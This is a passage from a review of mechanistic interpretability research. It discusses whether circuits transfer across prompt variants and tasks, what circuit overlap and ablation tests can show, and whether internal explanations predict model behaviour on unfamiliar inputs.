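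Because of this redundancy, counting only the connections found in every condition as shared would have discarded most of a working mechanism in the largest model. Connections found in all five conditions kept only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in that model. Connections found in at least three of the five kept at least 99 per cent in every model above 70 million parameters.

The researchers also ran a more direct test that did not depend on the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band and patched it into a prompt from another band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the patched model produced the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time. The result was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

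The tests might have been unable to detect a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A symbol at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse, so these six models used different parts for the two rules.

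The circuit tests detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. This positive control makes the main result much more convincing, although two rules designed to be different are easier to tell apart than two mechanisms that developed side by side in a language model.

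### Testing by component or by connection

How researchers test a circuit can hide differences between circuits. A component-level test keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one connection in the circuit, while a connection-level test keeps only the connections that the search selected. For example, if the search selected one of a head's 200 outgoing connections, the component-level test keeps all 200 and the connection-level test keeps only the selected one.

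Makou and colleagues tested the connections found in all five conditions both by connection and by component. In the largest model, accuracy was about 12 per cent by connection and about 97 per cent by component, a gap of 85 points. The gap was 22 points in the smallest model. The component-level score is misleading as evidence for the selected connections, because most of the performance came from connections the search had rejected.

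A component-level score may still be fair for a claim about components. If a researcher says only that certain heads are sufficient, keeping all their connections tests that claim. But testing by component makes it much easier for a circuit to transfer to other prompts, since a circuit that touches most of the network's components keeps most of the network. Makou and colleagues reasonably recommend testing by connection when comparing circuits from different prompts. The component-level score can also be lower than the connection-level score, as it was when Miller and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit.

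### What transfer can settle

The two studies changed different things about the prompts, which may explain why they appear to reach opposite conclusions. Makou and colleagues changed only the words within a fixed layout, while Rai and colleagues changed the layout, the phrasing and the position of the answer. The studies agree on the task that both studied in some form, continuing a repeated sequence, since all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions.

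The two studies also set different standards. For the copying task, Makou and colleagues mainly asked whether the circuit ranked the right word first, while Rai and colleagues measured how strongly the circuit preferred it. A transferred circuit that kept only half of the model's preference could still give the right answer every time. Some of the failures Rai and colleagues found might therefore have counted as successes under Makou and colleagues' standard.

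Neither study supports using overlap to decide whether two circuits share a mechanism. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers had an overlap of only 0.36 but transferred perfectly in both directions. Two indirect-object circuits, one for sentences with three people and one for sentences with an extra clause, had a higher overlap of 0.47 but did not transfer in either direction. Even circuits found on separate halves of the same prompts had an overlap of 0.58.

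The grouping method can go wrong for the same reason. It put the two-number and three-number additions into separate groups, although their circuits were interchangeable. Researchers who group prompts first should therefore test each group's circuit on the other groups, and merge any two groups whose circuits work on each other's prompts.

One-way transfer needs more cautious interpretation. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1 per cent on more common words, but circuits for common words scored only 71.7 per cent on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contained most of the connections in the common-word circuits. They repeated part of the study on subject-verb agreement, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the better direction of transfer reversed in four of the five models.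 Circuit size cannot explain the one-way transfers in Rai and colleagues' study, because all their circuits had the same number of connections. But that number may be far more than an easy version of a task needs and too few for a hard one.

Transfer in both directions is good but limited evidence of a shared mechanism. As the mixing experiment showed, a large circuit can work on two sets of prompts because it contains two mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also note that they keep or remove each connection at all word positions at once. If two bands used the same connection at different positions, the circuits would transfer even though the computations differed. Their tests also cannot detect different features within one component, or advantages smaller than about one to three percentage points. Their evidence comes from one family of models, two tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts.

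It therefore makes sense to repeat each search several times, test the circuits at the level of connections, and use the smallest ones that still work. If the circuits found on each set of prompts also work on the other, patching internal states between the two sets can test whether the model represents the information in the same way. If they repeatedly fail on the other set by a wide margin, in both directions, the researcher should explain the two sets separately, even if people would call them one task.

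## When two tasks use the same components, do they share a mechanism?

A mechanism shared by tasks that seem to have little in common is broader than a circuit that works for several versions of one task. The first influential claim of such a mechanism concerned induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads also contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If they are right, one simple operation helps explain the model's behaviour on many tasks.

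However, an induction head is only one part of a circuit, and some circuits, such as the indirect-object circuit, use it differently from others. Two tasks that both depend on an induction head may therefore share only one step.

### Indirect objects and coloured objects

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a model also reuses larger structures. Their first task was completing indirect-object sentences. Their second, Colored Objects, gives the model a list such as "a green cup, a red book and a black key" and asks for the colour of the book. GPT-2 small did poorly at this, so they studied GPT-2 medium. With a solved example at the start of each prompt, the model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for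 guessing.

They first looked for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium and found every type of head that Wang and colleagues had described in the smaller model. Their replication was more thorough than Wang and colleagues' own preliminary look. The negative mover head differed in that it attended only to the repeated name instead of to all the names, and it had the largest direct effect of any head.

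The researchers then used path patching to find the Colored Objects circuit. The two circuits have the same general plan but differ in the middle step:

| Step | Indirect object | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Mostly the same heads detect the object that the question repeats |
| Direct the mover heads | Three inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name | Three content gatherer heads pass on which object the question is about, which steers them towards its colour |
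| Produce the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and a negative mover head lowers the logit of the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy the colour |

The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either one, or 78 per cent. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover belong only to the indirect-object circuit, and the three content gatherers belong only to the other. Two random sets the same sizes as the circuits, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would share about two heads. Merullo and colleagues also point out that, in GPT-2 small, the year-span circuit has almost nothing in common with the indirect-object circuit.

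These figures show that the same heads matter to both tasks, but not that the heads do the same thing in each. The researchers tested some of the roles separately. For example, when they blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among the three colours. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9 per cent.

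### The four-head repair

The inhibition heads and the negative mover head contributed nothing useful to Colored Objects. The negative mover attended mostly to the first token of the prompt, which often means a head is idle. The inhibition heads attended to all three colours, and to the answer in the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. The inhibition heads did slight harm, since replacing their outputs improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1 to 3 per cent.

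On indirect-object sentences, these four heads attend to the wrong answer and so make it less likely. Merullo and colleagues predicted that they would do the same for colours if they attended to the right places. They therefore forced each of the four heads to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours:

| Heads changed | Accuracy on Colored Objects (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6 |
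| Negative mover only | 78.1 |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5 |
| All four | 93.7 |

The change introduced no new mistakes. It also affected later heads as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and slightly more to the right one, and their contribution to the logits roughly tripled. Across the model, heads that already had a large effect on the answer tended to show the largest increases in contribution (a correlation of 0.69).

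This result is stronger evidence than the overlap because it tested a prediction that could have failed. The inhibition heads might have affected the mover heads only when the prompt contained names, or only when a name occurred twice. In either case, the circuits would still have shared 25 heads, but redirecting the inhibition heads would not have changed what the mover heads did. The explanation counts as shared, rather than as two explanations listed together, because evidence from one task supported a prediction about the other.

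The rise to 93.7 per cent is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks, though. The researchers had to know the two wrong colours to set the attention, so in effect they supplied the answer by elimination. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours would have helped even if the two tasks had nothing else in common. The changes in the mover heads are better evidence, because the inhibition heads have only a small direct effect on the logits and must work mainly through later heads.

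The repair also shows what the heads can do on Colored Objects rather than what they normally do. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information the inhibition heads need arrives too late. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the model may not have finished working out which object the question is about by the time the inhibition heads run. The two tasks share a way of detecting repetition and a way of copying an answer. The same heads can also suppress wrong answers on both tasks, but without the repair the model uses them properly on only one.

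### Building circuits for harder tasks from simpler ones

If models reuse mechanisms, the circuit for a simple operation might be part of the circuit for a more complicated one. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested this in *Circuit Compositions* with ten operations on strings of symbols. Given A B C D, for example, "copy" returns the same string, "echo" returns A B C D D, and "swap" exchanges the first and last symbols to give D B C A. They trained a 58-million-parameter transformer on all ten operations and on combinations of them, then looked for a circuit for each operation.

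Their units were the individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. Their search gives every unit a weight between 0, which replaces its output with an average, and 1, which keeps it. Training then adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = mismatch with the full model's predictions + λ × sum of the weights

while gradually pushing each weight to 0 or 1. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. On Tracr networks, whose correct circuits are known in advance, the method found exactly the right units.

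The circuits for the six operations on a single string all scored above 0.94 on their own operation, where 1 is a perfect match with the model's predictions. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap were also good at copying, as one would expect if they contained a copying mechanism. But related operations often require the same output at most positions. Echoing "A B C D" gives "A B C D D", so a circuit that can only copy will get the first four symbols right and seem good at echoing. Mondorf and colleagues therefore also scored the circuits only at positions where the two operations require different symbols, such as the fifth position in this example.

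A circuit's success on another operation is easier to interpret than its failure. When the researchers tested the copy circuit on echo, for instance, they left the ablated units set to their average activations on copy prompts. Those averages might carry the instruction to copy, so they could make the circuit fail even if it had every component that echoing needs.

Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits through set operations, such as taking every unit that belongs to either of two circuits. They report that the combined circuits account for the model's behaviour on tasks beyond those of the original circuits. A circuit can succeed on two tasks by containing two separate mechanisms, as the experiment with mixed addition and entity-binding prompts showed, so success on further tasks is more informative than success on the original two.

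A combined circuit still needs to be compared with circuits for other tasks, because it may succeed just by including components that every task uses. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to write steps of proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Simple tasks, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, use one rule, while combined tasks, such as proving "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, use several. The researchers ablated everything except the circuits for the simple rules that a combined task requires. Sparse models, in which three quarters of the weights are zero, retained 92 per cent of their correct predictions. But they retained 72 per cent with circuits for the wrong simple rules, compared with 33 per cent with random components. Having the right rules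 therefore added only 20 percentage points, and much of the rest probably came from components that handle the format the proofs share.

The search also selected components for the combined tasks that it had not selected for any of their simple rules. If these components do the combining, ablating them should harm the combined tasks and spare the simple ones. Sheng and Fu tried this on four models. Two had learned only from correct answers, and two had then had reinforcement learning, in which rewards for correct answers adjust the model. Accuracy on the combined tasks before and after the ablation, in per cent, was:

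| Combined task | Ordinary model | Sparse model | Ordinary model with reinforcement learning | Sparse model with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And-or | 53.5 → 53.5 | 85.5 → 85.5 | 53.5 → 53.5 | 100 → 93.0 |
| Or-and | 100 → 62.0 | 99.5 → 98.5 | 99.0 → 77.0 | 99.5 → 94.0 |
| And-or-and | 53.5 → 36.0 | 85.0 → 84.5 | 53.5 → 4.5 | 99.0 → 46.0 |
| Nested and | 99.5 → 0 | 99.5 → 0 | 99.5 → 99.0 | 99.5 → 40.5 |
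| Nested or | 30.5 → 30.0 | 70.0 → 70.0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 97.5 → 29.5 |

Accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 97.5 per cent or higher throughout. The sparse model with reinforcement learning got worse at all five combined tasks, which is good evidence that they needed something the simple tasks did not. Across the four models, however, nine of the 20 results changed by a point or less, including one where the researchers had ablated almost 54,000 components. A search can therefore assign many components to one task alone even though the task doesn't need them.

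The results of the two experiments aren't fully consistent. Keeping only the circuits for the simple rules preserved 92 per cent of predictions in sparse models, even though it also removed the extra components. In the other experiment, three of the tasks in the last column lost more than half of their accuracy. The first experiment averaged over three training runs and the second used one, which may explain part of the difference.

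### Circuits for unrelated tasks also overlap

High overlap between related tasks is evidence of a shared mechanism only if unrelated tasks overlap much less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) examined six tasks in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each unit mattered and kept the top 10 per cent as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

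They measured consistency by the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts:

reuse = average of (units in both the prompt's and the task's circuit) / (units in the prompt's circuit)

If a prompt's circuit has 20 heads and blocks and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 0.85. They measured specificity by ablating circuits and comparing the damage:

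specificity gap = (accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit) − (average accuracy lost on it after ablating another task's circuit)

For example, if ablating the addition circuit costs 60 points of accuracy on addition and ablating the other circuits costs 58 on average, the gap is 2 points. The researchers ran everything with both EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different way of tracing the answer back through the layers:

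| Units | Method | Median reuse (%) | Average specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 26.8 |

At the level of heads and blocks, the same components recur from prompt to prompt, but ablating another task's circuit harms a task almost as much as ablating its own. At the level of neurons, ablating a task's own circuit does far more harm than ablating another task's, but the recurring neurons make up only about 4 per cent of what mattered on a typical prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, learned features gave much the same results as neurons. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

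Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of overlap, including those of the string operations and Colored Objects, did not establish whether the shared components carried out a shared algorithm or were simply necessary for every task. Their own results show that the second effect can be large. Circuits of heads and blocks found with EAP-IG for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while those found with EAP-IG and RelP for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. The choice of search method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Merullo and colleagues' overlap of 25 heads out of 32 should be compared to the overlap with unrelated tasks in the same model, found by the same method, rather than to the two heads expected by chance.

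High consistency is also weak evidence of a mechanism. Li and Subramani followed a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, through its training on about 4 trillion tokens. Consistency was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, when the model still performed near chance on most of the tasks, so the recurring components can't have been a mechanism for solving those tasks.

### What the specificity gap can and cannot detect

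The tiny gap for heads and blocks partly reflects how much of the network the ablation removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition consisted of 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Another circuit of this kind would almost certainly overlap with it, and removing either should ruin performance on almost any task. The neuron circuits in the same model contained, on average, less than 1 per cent of the neurons, so changing the granularity also changed the amount of damage. When the researchers enlarged the neuron circuits by keeping the top 30 per cent of neurons for each prompt instead of the top 10 per cent, the gaps fell to 18.1 and 14.8 points.

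The objection applies more clearly to MLP blocks than to heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of those in the model. Only three were attention heads, although each circuit had roughly 30 to 45 heads. One of the three attended mostly to the beginning-of-text token. Another gave 34 per cent of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47 per cent to the names in indirect-object sentences. This second head may have a general role, such as collecting the items a question is about, but its attention shows only where it gets information, not what it does with it.

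Merullo and colleagues compared only attention heads and let the MLP blocks compute as usual, so their circuits left out most of these shared components. Their result could still be partly due to heads that many unrelated tasks need, but a comparison dominated by MLP blocks can't show this.

Li and Subramani also reply to their own objection, suggesting that reuse may be how models generalise. A model with a separate mechanism for each task would have no way to handle a new one. In-context learning, for instance, probably works because the model can apply the same retrieval operations to new material. On this view, the shared components are worth studying in themselves, and a low specificity gap does not count against the explanation.

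The reply is reasonable, but the gap cannot show whether it is true. The gap will be near zero when two tasks share a mechanism. It will also be near zero when both tasks need some MLP block to turn tokens into a usable form, even if everything after that is different. A polysemantic component could also perform one computation for addition and another for Boolean logic, so ablating it would harm both. Researchers therefore have to find out what a shared component contributes to each task.

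Setting aside the shared components doesn't solve the problem. Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For addition, this removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, it harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

### How ties can create an overlap

Overlap can also come from an arbitrary detail of the calculation. Sheng and Fu compared the attention heads that mattered in an ordinary model and a sparse one, both trained on the Lean proofs. For each model, they listed the ten heads, out of 1,024, with the most circuit connections passing through them. On proofs that both models got right, the lists had an average overlap of 0.67, equivalent to two lists of ten sharing eight heads.

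But many heads had the same count. The program broke ties by the order it listed the heads in, so it tended to choose the same ones in both models. When the researchers broke ties at random, without changing the circuits or the counts, the overlap fell to 0.03, or less than one shared head per pair of lists. A different method of scoring heads, which produced no ties at the cut-off, gave an overlap of 0.006, about the level expected by chance.

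The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could use differently numbered heads for the same purpose, and the low figures don't show that the models work differently. Comparing two tasks within one model avoids this problem, but ties can inflate that overlap in the same way. Anyone who reports an overlap should say how they broke ties and check that breaking them at random gives a similar result.

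The counts were also a poor guide to which heads mattered. Across nine tasks, the lists for the ordinary model had 90 entries, and only 31 were heads that ranked among the hundred most important for the task when the researchers ablated heads one at a time. Choosing heads at random would have given about nine.

### What a shared-mechanism claim needs

Overlap is a good reason to suspect that two tasks share a mechanism, but researchers need four further kinds of evidence before they believe it:

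1. **Transfer between the tasks.** The part that the tasks supposedly share should work on both, whichever task researchers used to find it. They should score it on outputs that differ between the tasks and compare it with equally large circuits from unrelated ones.
2. **The same role in each task.** Researchers should change the information that a shared component supposedly carries and check that the answer changes in the corresponding way on both tasks.
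3. **Little harm to unrelated tasks.** Ablating the shared part should damage both tasks and leave others mostly intact. If everything fails, the component may be something the network always needs, or the ablation may have pushed the network into an abnormal state.
4. **A successful prediction from one task to the other.** Researchers should design an intervention using only what they learned from the first task, and say in advance how it will affect the answers and the later components on the second.

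The third requirement needs some care if models generalise by reusing mechanisms, because a widely used mechanism will matter to many tasks. Researchers can allow for this by saying beforehand which tasks should depend on the mechanism. For example, ablating heads that copy words from the prompt should harm any task whose answer appears there, but should have much less effect on recalling a fact that the prompt doesn't mention. Even if a mechanism is very broad, researchers can then predict that the model will still be able to do some tasks without it.

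Merullo and colleagues' repair is a good example of the fourth kind of evidence, which makes their claim about the mover heads fairly convincing. It would be more convincing if ablating those heads did not impair tasks that involve no copying. Their evidence does not support the broader claim that one complete circuit performs both tasks, because the middle step differs between them. Researchers should therefore specify which steps two tasks share and test those steps separately from the rest of the circuit.

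## Can an explanation predict behaviour that has not been observed?

A mechanistic explanation can help predict the effect of an intervention, the model's behaviour on new inputs of the same kind, and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. For example, the claim that GPT-2 small completes indirect-object sentences by avoiding the repeated name implies that reversing the signals about that name will change the answer from "Mary" to "John". It also implies that the model will complete "When Anna and Peter went to the office, Peter gave a key to" with "Anna". Using the claim to predict what the model will do with the same sentence in German is riskier than either of these, because the model may handle unfamiliar inputs with a different mechanism.

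A deep explanation of one behaviour should let researchers predict precisely how the model will respond to interventions and to new prompts of the same kind, including its mistakes. But they can predict little about its response to unfamiliar inputs unless the explanation also covers when the model uses the mechanism.

A broad explanation that states a rule the model follows on many tasks implies particular answers on tasks nobody has tried. One that only lists heads that preserve performance on ten tasks may suggest that ablating them will harm an eleventh, but it doesn't imply what the model will answer. Transfer between prompt variants doesn't provide that prediction either, since a researcher can run a circuit on new prompts without understanding it. The four-head repair did test a prediction on a second task, but the prediction was about an intervention.

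### Predicting which answers are correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt was correct. They mainly studied Llama-3 8B on five tasks:

1. Indirect objects.
2. PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price falls between two others.
3. RAVEL, which tests recall of facts.
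4. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.
5. UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction.

They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency format or the wording, and chose changes that made the model less accurate. For example, accuracy on indirect objects fell from 98 to 83 per cent when the names came from another language.

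Both of their methods start with an algorithm that earlier researchers had proposed for the task. They search the residual stream for the place that holds one of the algorithm's variables, much as Mueller and colleagues searched for the carried 1 in addition. For indirect objects, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. The first method, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

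1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the activity that should hold the variable. Suppose the answer is the first name.
2. Patch this activity into a run on a familiar prompt that the model has already answered correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the first name in the familiar prompt, as the algorithm implies, even if it previously gave the second.
4. Repeat with other familiar prompts. The more often the result agrees with the algorithm, the more likely the answer to the new prompt is to be correct.

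The idea is that if the activity has the right effect in other sentences, the model probably reached its answer by its usual procedure. Value probing, the second method, is cheaper because it needs no patched runs once researchers have located the variable:

1. Record the activity at the same place on familiar prompts.
2. Train a simple classifier to tell from this activity which value the variable has, "first" or "second".
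3. Apply the classifier to the new prompt and take the probability of the likelier value as the score. A score of 0.98 suggests that the answer is correct, while 0.55 suggests that the activity does not clearly represent either value and the answer may be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared these with methods that ignore causal role. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. Another is a probe, in this case a classifier that learns to separate correct from incorrect answers using the activity at the last token of the prompt. They scored every method by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table shows scores on familiar prompts, then on changed ones, with the best of four versions of confidence each time:

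| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, new currency format | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, new language for names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| RAVEL, new language | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 | 0.603 → 0.691 | 0.924 → 0.939 |
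| MMLU, distracting text added | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, new wording | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the probe did better than counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks, so testing only those prompts would have given researchers little reason to consider causal role. Huang and colleagues also tested ten changes to the prompts, and counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions on eight of them. It improved the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. However, its lead on RAVEL and UnlearnHP in the table was small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers increased the length in UnlearnHP, one version of the confidence method scored 0.931 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860.

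Value probing was much less reliable, although it used the same causal variables, so knowing where a variable is does not guarantee good predictions. Predictions also depend on the quality of the explanation. For MMLU, the proposed algorithm covers only the multiple-choice format that the questions share, not the law or algebra needed to answer them, and on familiar questions neither causal method beat confidence.

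The near-perfect scores on indirect objects deserve some caution. Huang and colleagues say that the expected value of the variable can come from either the model's answer or the prompt, and anyone who takes it from an indirect-object prompt already knows the correct answer.

Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model on the new prompt and recording its internal activity. It judges an answer the model has already given, which could be very useful for catching errors, but it tests an explanation less strictly than predicting beforehand which prompts the model will get wrong.

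### Predicting which rule a model has learned

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made their predictions without running the models on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. If o(j) and c(j) are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first j symbols of a string of length n, the rules are:

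equal count: o(n) = c(n)

nested: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j

A model could classify bracket strings by checking whether they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by checking whether the brackets are correctly nested. The training data contained only strings that satisfy both rules, such as "(())", or neither, such as "())", so a model could get every one right with either rule. The researchers then tested the models on strings like "))((", which have equal counts but are not nested.

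All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on familiar strings, but they disagreed about unfamiliar ones. Sixty-six accepted every unfamiliar string, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent, as the nested rule requires. Another 18 accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis. They could not have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of those that should be rejected.

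The researchers looked for signs of the nested rule in the attention heads. A position violates nesting if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point. They called a head hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string separated violating positions from the rest on at least 80 per cent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds. One-layer models never had such heads and never learned the nested rule. Among the 180 deeper models, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. But only 68 per cent of the deeper models that rejected most of these strings had a hierarchical head, so the absence of one was much less informative than its presence.

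Li and colleagues also predicted the rules of models that they had left out when fitting their predictors. They compared the hierarchical heads with general statistics about attention, and with the training settings alone, such as the number of layers and the penalty on large weights. The AUCs were:

| Information used | Similar models seen before | New combination of depth and weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
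| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the predictor's training data included models with the same settings, predictions based on the network's internals were less accurate than predictions based on how it had been trained. The heads were useful only for new combinations of settings, where predictions from the settings were little better than guessing. Without the comparison to training settings, the score of 0.85 would have looked like a clear success for interpretability.

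A second experiment used 79 models that turned English statements into questions. They could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules produce the same question from "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" but different ones from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The researchers looked for heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary. Of the models with such a head, 76 per cent followed the main-clause rule, and 85 per cent of the models that followed the rule had one. These figures imply that about two-thirds of all the models followed the rule, so predicting from the head was only modestly better than always guessing that rule. The AUC on held-out models was 0.76.

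### Heads that predict a rule without causing it

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads implemented the rules they predicted by ablating them, which meant forcing them to attend equally to every earlier position. One type of hierarchical head in the parentheses models always attended to violations. Ablating these heads made the models follow the nested rule less, as expected. The other type, sign-matching heads, attended to violations only if the string's last position was itself a violation, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. Models with sign-matching heads also tended to follow the nested rule, but ablating the heads made them follow it more, so the heads had been working against the rule they predicted.

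However, this result applies to heads classified by their attention on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings attended to violations on unfamiliar ones instead. When the researchers classified heads by their attention on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nested rule. So the heads that worked against the rule were not quite the same group as those identified from familiar strings alone.

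The English models are a cleaner example because the researchers ablated the same heads they had identified on familiar sentences. Removing them changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average. However, other heads might have compensated, and Li and colleagues regard a lack of effect as weak evidence against a mechanism. They present the heads that work against their rule as proof that this can happen, not as a general result.

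### Why prediction and causation come apart

Huang and colleagues found that causal features predicted best, while Li and colleagues found features that predicted a behaviour without causing it. Both results can be true because the first study compared answers from one model and the second compared many models. A head that develops alongside a rule during training may remain a good sign of the rule without causing it. Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which geneticists can link to people's tolerance of painkillers.

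A sign reliably predicts behaviour only while the two stay connected, and new circumstances may break that connection. This may partly explain why the hierarchical heads predicted less well under new training settings. A sign can also mislead someone trying to change a model. Ablating the sign-matching heads to weaken the nested rule would have strengthened it instead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that accurate prediction does not by itself establish a mechanism that people can manipulate.

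An explanation can also pass causal tests on known prompts but predict poorly on new ones. Huang and colleagues measured how often patching a location in the model changed its answer as the proposed algorithm implied. Locations that scored higher on this test were usually better at predicting whether the model's answer would be correct, but some in early layers had strong causal effects and predicted poorly on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers suggest that the model computes the variables at these locations easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the indirect-object task, for instance, a model might identify the repeated name correctly and still make a mistake later.

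Causal results can also change with the inputs. When Li and colleagues ablated all attention patterns in the parentheses models, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but accuracy on unfamiliar strings often changed a lot. The two effects were weakly correlated, at 0.24. Testing only familiar strings would have made the attention patterns seem almost irrelevant.

### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

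*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could reveal weaknesses that ordinary tests of a model's answers miss, but only if its claims meet three standards. A claim should be falsifiable, so that a specific test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis or slightly change the inputs. And it should be predictive, so that researchers can use it to predict what will happen under stated conditions before anyone looks.

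They illustrate why reproducibility is not enough with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form. Suppose that every doctor in the training text is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men. Both interpretations would fit every sentence like those in the training text, however often researchers repeated the analysis, but only the first would suggest that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a female doctor, or about a man with another job, would distinguish the two interpretations.

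Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standards. Concept bottleneck models are networks trained to base their answers on concepts that experts have chosen.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

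The ratings are broad judgements, and the list does not include circuits. The "no" for prediction from attention patterns seems too harsh, since Li and colleagues used these patterns to predict the behaviour of unseen models, at least in small networks. The standards are more useful when applied to particular claims than to whole families of methods.

### A fair test of prediction

A fair test of an explanation has three requirements:

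1. **Predictions fixed in advance.** Researchers should write down the inputs, the expected answers and what would count as failure. Otherwise they can explain away a wrong prediction by saying that another mechanism took over.
2. **A baseline without access to internals.** Another forecaster should get the same examples of the model's behaviour and the same time and computing power, but no information from inside the network.
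3. **Unfamiliar inputs.** These should include inputs on which rival explanations disagree. The strings with equal counts but no nesting are a good example, because any model's answers to them favour one rule over the other.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that meets the first two requirements fairly well. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each copy learned a hidden rule that used between one and four of those pieces. A language model then received ten of each copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability method, and proposed a rule. A second language model applied the proposed rule to 90 other cases.

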